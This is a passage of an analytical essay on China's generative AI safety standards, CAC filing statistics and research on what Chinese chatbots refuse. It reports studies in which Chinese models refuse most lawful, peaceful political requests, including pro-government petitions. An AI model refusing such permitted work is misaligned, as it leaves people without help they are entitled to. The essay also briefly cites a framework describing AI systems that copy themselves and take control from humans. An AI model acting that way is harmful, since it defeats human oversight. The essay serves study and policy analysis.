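The appendix also makes some requirements easier to meet. Read literally, the main text requires a chatbot to refuse every obviously extreme question and answer all the others, and requires companies to filter all illegal and unhealthy information out of their training data. No model or filter is that reliable. Only the reference appendix allows a 5% margin for refusals and a 4% margin for data, so a company that ignored it would face a stricter rule. Most companies therefore have good reason to treat the appendix as the test they have to pass, especially as the filing checklist in Guangzhou already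 includes keywords and test questions.

### Companion standards

SAMR and SAC issued two more recommended standards on the same day as GB/T 45654, and all three took effect together. GB/T 45652 covers the security of data for pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large general data set, and for fine-tuning, the later training that adjusts its behaviour. GB/T 45674 covers data annotation, including annotation rules, annotators and checks on their work. TC260 presents both as optional companions to GB/T 45654 for when companies need to focus on one of these subjects.

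Labelling is the exception because its standard, GB 45438, is mandatory. It took effect together with a CAC regulation on labelling AI-generated content. GB/T 45654 requires labels to follow "relevant national regulations and the requirements of standards documents" without naming any. It still lists the 2023 guide as a reference, but not GB 45438. A company relying on that list could make its captions too small and break a binding rule.

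### Long-term risks in a separate framework

In September 2024, four months after the draft that left out the long-term risks, TC260 returned to them in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a general guide to AI risks and ways to reduce them. The framework describes a possible future in which AI systems acquire outside resources, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. It also warns that AI could help people without expert knowledge make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, made preventing a loss of control one of its principles.

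The framework covers these dangers at more length than TC260-003, which has a single sentence on them. But the framework is guidance and sets no pass rate for self-replication or weapons knowledge, and GB/T 45654 does not refer to it. A provider can therefore meet every item in the new national standard without testing its model for either risk.

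## 2024 to 2026: the standards in use

In 2024, a company preparing to launch a chatbot assessed it against TC260-003, using its own staff or a hired assessor. Since November 2025, companies have been able to use GB/T 45654 instead. A service that then passes both the local and the central CAC review receives a number and is added to the CAC's public list.

In *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, the Cyberspace Administration of China tells providers of live services to display the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Users can therefore find out whether a chatbot has been filed, but the notice includes no test scores.

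### How many services have passed

The CAC accepted filings for 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). It accepted another 446 in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total reached 988 by June 30, 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The latest figure comes from the November notice.

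| Date | Services filed, total | New filings per month since the previous row | Applications registered, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | 16 | – |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 20 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 37 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 40 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 64 | 955 |

Filings rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024 mostly because the 2023 count covers only four months, as the first services passed on 31 August. Singer and Sheehan take the increase as a sign that Beijing was becoming confident it could control what the models produce, but the monthly pace barely rose in 2024. It nearly doubled in 2025 and has risen again since.

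Registrations have recently grown even faster. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 applications, while the CAC filed 133 services. Filed services are concentrated in a few places. Beijing alone had more than 200 at the start of 2026, about 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

The November notice covers completed filings and one change to an existing filing. It does not give the number of applications refused, withdrawn or still pending. Without those numbers, nobody outside the CAC can calculate a pass rate, and the growth could come from more applicants, quicker reviews or an easier test.

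Apple's case shows how a foreign company can meet the requirements by working with a Chinese one. Outside China, Apple's assistant Siri passes questions it can't answer to ChatGPT. For China, Apple made a deal with Alibaba, whose Qwen3 model has to pass the same test as other Chinese models, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025). By November 2026, Apple Intelligence had completed filing for tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

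### What the press has reported about the test

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the CAC required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers were safe. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) quotes the passage.

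The first range is 10 to 35 times the 2,000 questions that TC260-003 recommends, and the second is 10 to 20 times the recommended 500. Officials may have asked for more questions than the document recommends, or companies may have prepared extra ones to be safe. The newspaper attributed the first range to "people familiar with the matter" and gave no separate source for the second, so neither can be checked.

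In December 2025 the same newspaper described a test of 2,000 questions, updated at least once a month. This figure matches the written standards, while the earlier, larger one came from people describing what the regulator wanted in practice. The two figures could both have been accurate at the same time, so the test had not necessarily shrunk.

9to5Mac's summary of the December article also merges two tests. It says Apple's model must refuse at least 95% of the 2,000 questions, but in the standards the 95% rate applies only to a separate, smaller bank of questions that a model should refuse.

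The December article also described a "cottage industry" of agencies that help companies prepare, again citing unnamed people. The 2024 press report quoted in the second Language Log post on the subject gives this some earlier support, as it relied on staff at groups that help companies through the process. Such groups would be well placed to know what officials ask for, but they also make money because the test is difficult, so their descriptions should be treated with some caution.

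Singer and Sheehan report that specialised CAC teams audited models, focusing strongly on how often the models answered politically sensitive questions appropriately. If so, a company can't rely entirely on its own test questions.

### After launch

TC260 has also started to write guidance for services that are already running. In September 2025 its secretariat released a practice guide on security emergencies in generative AI services. China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) dates the guide 15 September. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. It ranks their severity by criteria such as business losses and the importance of the affected service and data, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025).

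The guide's ranking by severity fills a gap in the Interim Measures, whose rule on correcting and reporting illegal output did not distinguish between one bad answer and a failure affecting a whole service. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) treats the guide mainly as a tool of content control, though it notes that the guide also covers cyberattacks. As a practice guide, it has no legal force.

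Chinese bodies are promoting similar work abroad. In August 2026, MIIT and others submitted a revised draft on managing security incidents in generative AI to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency (ITU, *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI*, 2026).

The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, it dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). At the end of June, filed services and registered applications together numbered fewer than 1,600. Unless the CAC counted products very differently in the campaign, most of the 14,000 had never been filed or registered.

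### What Chinese models refuse to answer

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on social media. For most models, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

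When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were also completely inaccurate, and one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important factor in why Chinese models refuse more, though they say their study doesn't prove it. They found that whether a question was in Chinese or English mattered much less than where the model came from. The difference between languages would probably be large if the models refused more because they learn from an internet that censors have already cleaned. The gap between Chinese and American models was also much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which makes it less likely that the Chinese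 models are just weaker or more cautious in general.

The study provides even less evidence about TC260's standards. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, before TC260-003 was final, so their refusals can't result from companies applying the finished document. They may reflect the Interim Measures or China's older censorship rules. Only DeepSeek, which the researchers tested in 2025, could have been prepared using the final standard.

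Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with a more careful design. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, one set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. The versions differed only in the city names and the word for the government.

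| Models, asked in English | Refused when set in China | Refused when set abroad | Refused when set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The model and the task were the same each time, so general caution can't explain this difference. The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising other people, even when the request supported the government. They refused 24% of requests to express a pro-government opinion and 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of one.

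When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between China and abroad fell from about 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models more often avoided requests without openly refusing, for example by directing the user to official channels. Such responses made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

These results suggest that companies go further than the written standard. TC260 says a chatbot should refuse questions that are "obviously extreme", and a peaceful petition in support of the government is hard to describe that way. Still, Liu and colleagues can't tell whether regulation, training data or ordinary safety training caused the refusals. The American models, which Chinese regulators do not control, also became more cautious when a request mentioned China. Training data may affect American models too. Fortune (2026) describes a study in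 *Nature* that traced the influence of Chinese state media through training data to models' answers.

Neither experiment shows how much of the refusal comes from the model and how much from the filters around it. Pan and Xu used programming interfaces, which may behave differently from the phone apps people use in China. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's content filter as refusals and could not separate them from the model's own behaviour.

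When American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers, much of the censorship disappeared, according to the December Wall Street Journal article *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025). But some of it is in the models themselves. *R1dacted* (2025) examines censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model using 10,030 prompts that R1 was prone to censor. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, censored only 13.4% of them. Using prompts chosen for R1's censorship exaggerates the contrast, but the two models evidently behaved quite differently even though they came from the same company and were subject to the same law.

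A better test of the standards would compare the same filed service with its filters on and off, before and after a company adapted it to TC260's requirements. Officials have some of the means to do this, which outside researchers generally lack, since the Guangzhou office asks applicants for test accounts with the filters on and with them off.

### Political control and other harms

A common criticism is that the standards are mainly a tool for political censorship. CSET (2025) says they reflect the leadership's concern about output the Communist Party finds objectionable. The refusal experiments and the reported CAC audits also support the criticism.

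Only eight of the 31 listed risks concern core socialist values, so the list is broader than this criticism suggests. Chen and Xu (2025) argue in *State, society, and market* that foreign scholars overlook the many Chinese content rules with no obvious political purpose, such as those against gore, vulgarity and discrimination. The rules may have some real benefits. Researchers outside China told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese chatbots often produce less violence and pornography and are less likely to steer people towards self-harm.

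Politics is clearly the first priority, though not the only one. TC260 recommended more blocked keywords for the group on core socialist values than for any other. Sheehan makes much the same judgement in Woo's article, and adds that some people in the system care deeply about AI's other effects, especially on children. He also warns that Chinese chatbots can be easier than American ones to trick into giving dangerous information when users write in English.

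### Small companies and enforcement

Compliance is probably hardest for small companies. A start-up needs the same keyword library and question banks as Alibaba but has fewer people to write them. Singer and Sheehan call the requirements highly burdensome, but they also say that TC260 gave developers a clearer path to compliance. A company that knows the test can at least plan for it. A company that builds on a filed model can use registration, which saves substantial work because it doesn't require the security assessment report.

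The number of new companies hasn't fallen either. China gained 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*. This is weak evidence that filing is easy, because the CAC filed only 240 services in the same six months. Nearly all of the new companies must have been doing something else, such as selling to businesses or building on other people's models.

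In the introduction to its translation of GB/T 45654, CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures when companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. The CAC has a powerful means of enforcement because it can withhold a filing number, but that power is greatest before launch. In September and October 2026 the CAC reported only one change to a filing, although more than 1,100 services were on the list. Companies had surely updated far more than one model in those two months. They may have repeated their own assessments, as the standards expect, but the CAC's notice doesn't show whether they did.

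Rules on a chatbot's answers are much easier to check than rules on its training data. An official with a test account can ask a chatbot about Taiwan in a few seconds. To find out whether its training data contains personal information without a legal basis, the official needs access to the data or has to trust the company's records. I therefore expect stronger enforcement of the rules on answers.

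Some evidence suggests that officials look at data too. Pan and Xu quote a CAC account of its 2025 campaign, according to which BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for web crawling. In the same account, the CAC praises other companies for blocking political and pornographic content more accurately.

The pressure officials put on companies may depend on the wider political mood. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing alternates between prioritizing control and growth. It tightened control over technology companies between 2020 and 2022, when it felt technologically strong, then relaxed after ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored its confidence, but the economy was still weak, so Beijing now has reasons both to tighten control and to support growth.

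GB/T 45654 fits that mixed picture because it makes verdicts stricter but drops requirements. Singer and Sheehan also suggest that regulators might tolerate some bad answers because a chatbot's mistake reaches one user, while a social media post can reach millions. That would make a 10% allowance for banned content less surprising.

### Companies as authors of the rules

Companies that need the CAC's approval also help TC260 write the requirements, which creates a conflict of interest. According to Singer and Sheehan, Baidu and other large companies also quietly lobbied for changes to the April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures.

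The best defence of this arrangement is that engineers know which demands are impossible, and the record partly supports it. TC260 dropped its impossible ban on erroneous answers before it issued TC260-003. If companies also wanted a lower pass mark at that stage, they didn't get it.

The later deletions are harder to judge, because TC260 gave no reasons for them. CSET also says that China's standards body has become less transparent and often delays publication. The delay in publishing GB/T 45654 gave companies in the drafting group an advantage over their competitors.

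Chen and Xu see a wider role for companies, arguing that they produce China's AI safeguards together with the state and society. Some of their evidence comes from user agreements. Baidu's terms for Ernie Bot prohibit content that damages international relations or peace, and Chen and Xu could find no obvious legal source for this rule. When a user asks about a war between China and the United States, Ernie Bot often adds a warning about the devastation of war and the need for dialogue.

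This shows that companies make their own choices, though not necessarily freely. A company that lets through a forbidden answer risks trouble with the CAC, while adding a vague extra rule to its terms of use does it little harm. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that companies may refuse too many requests because refusing too few would have worse consequences for them.
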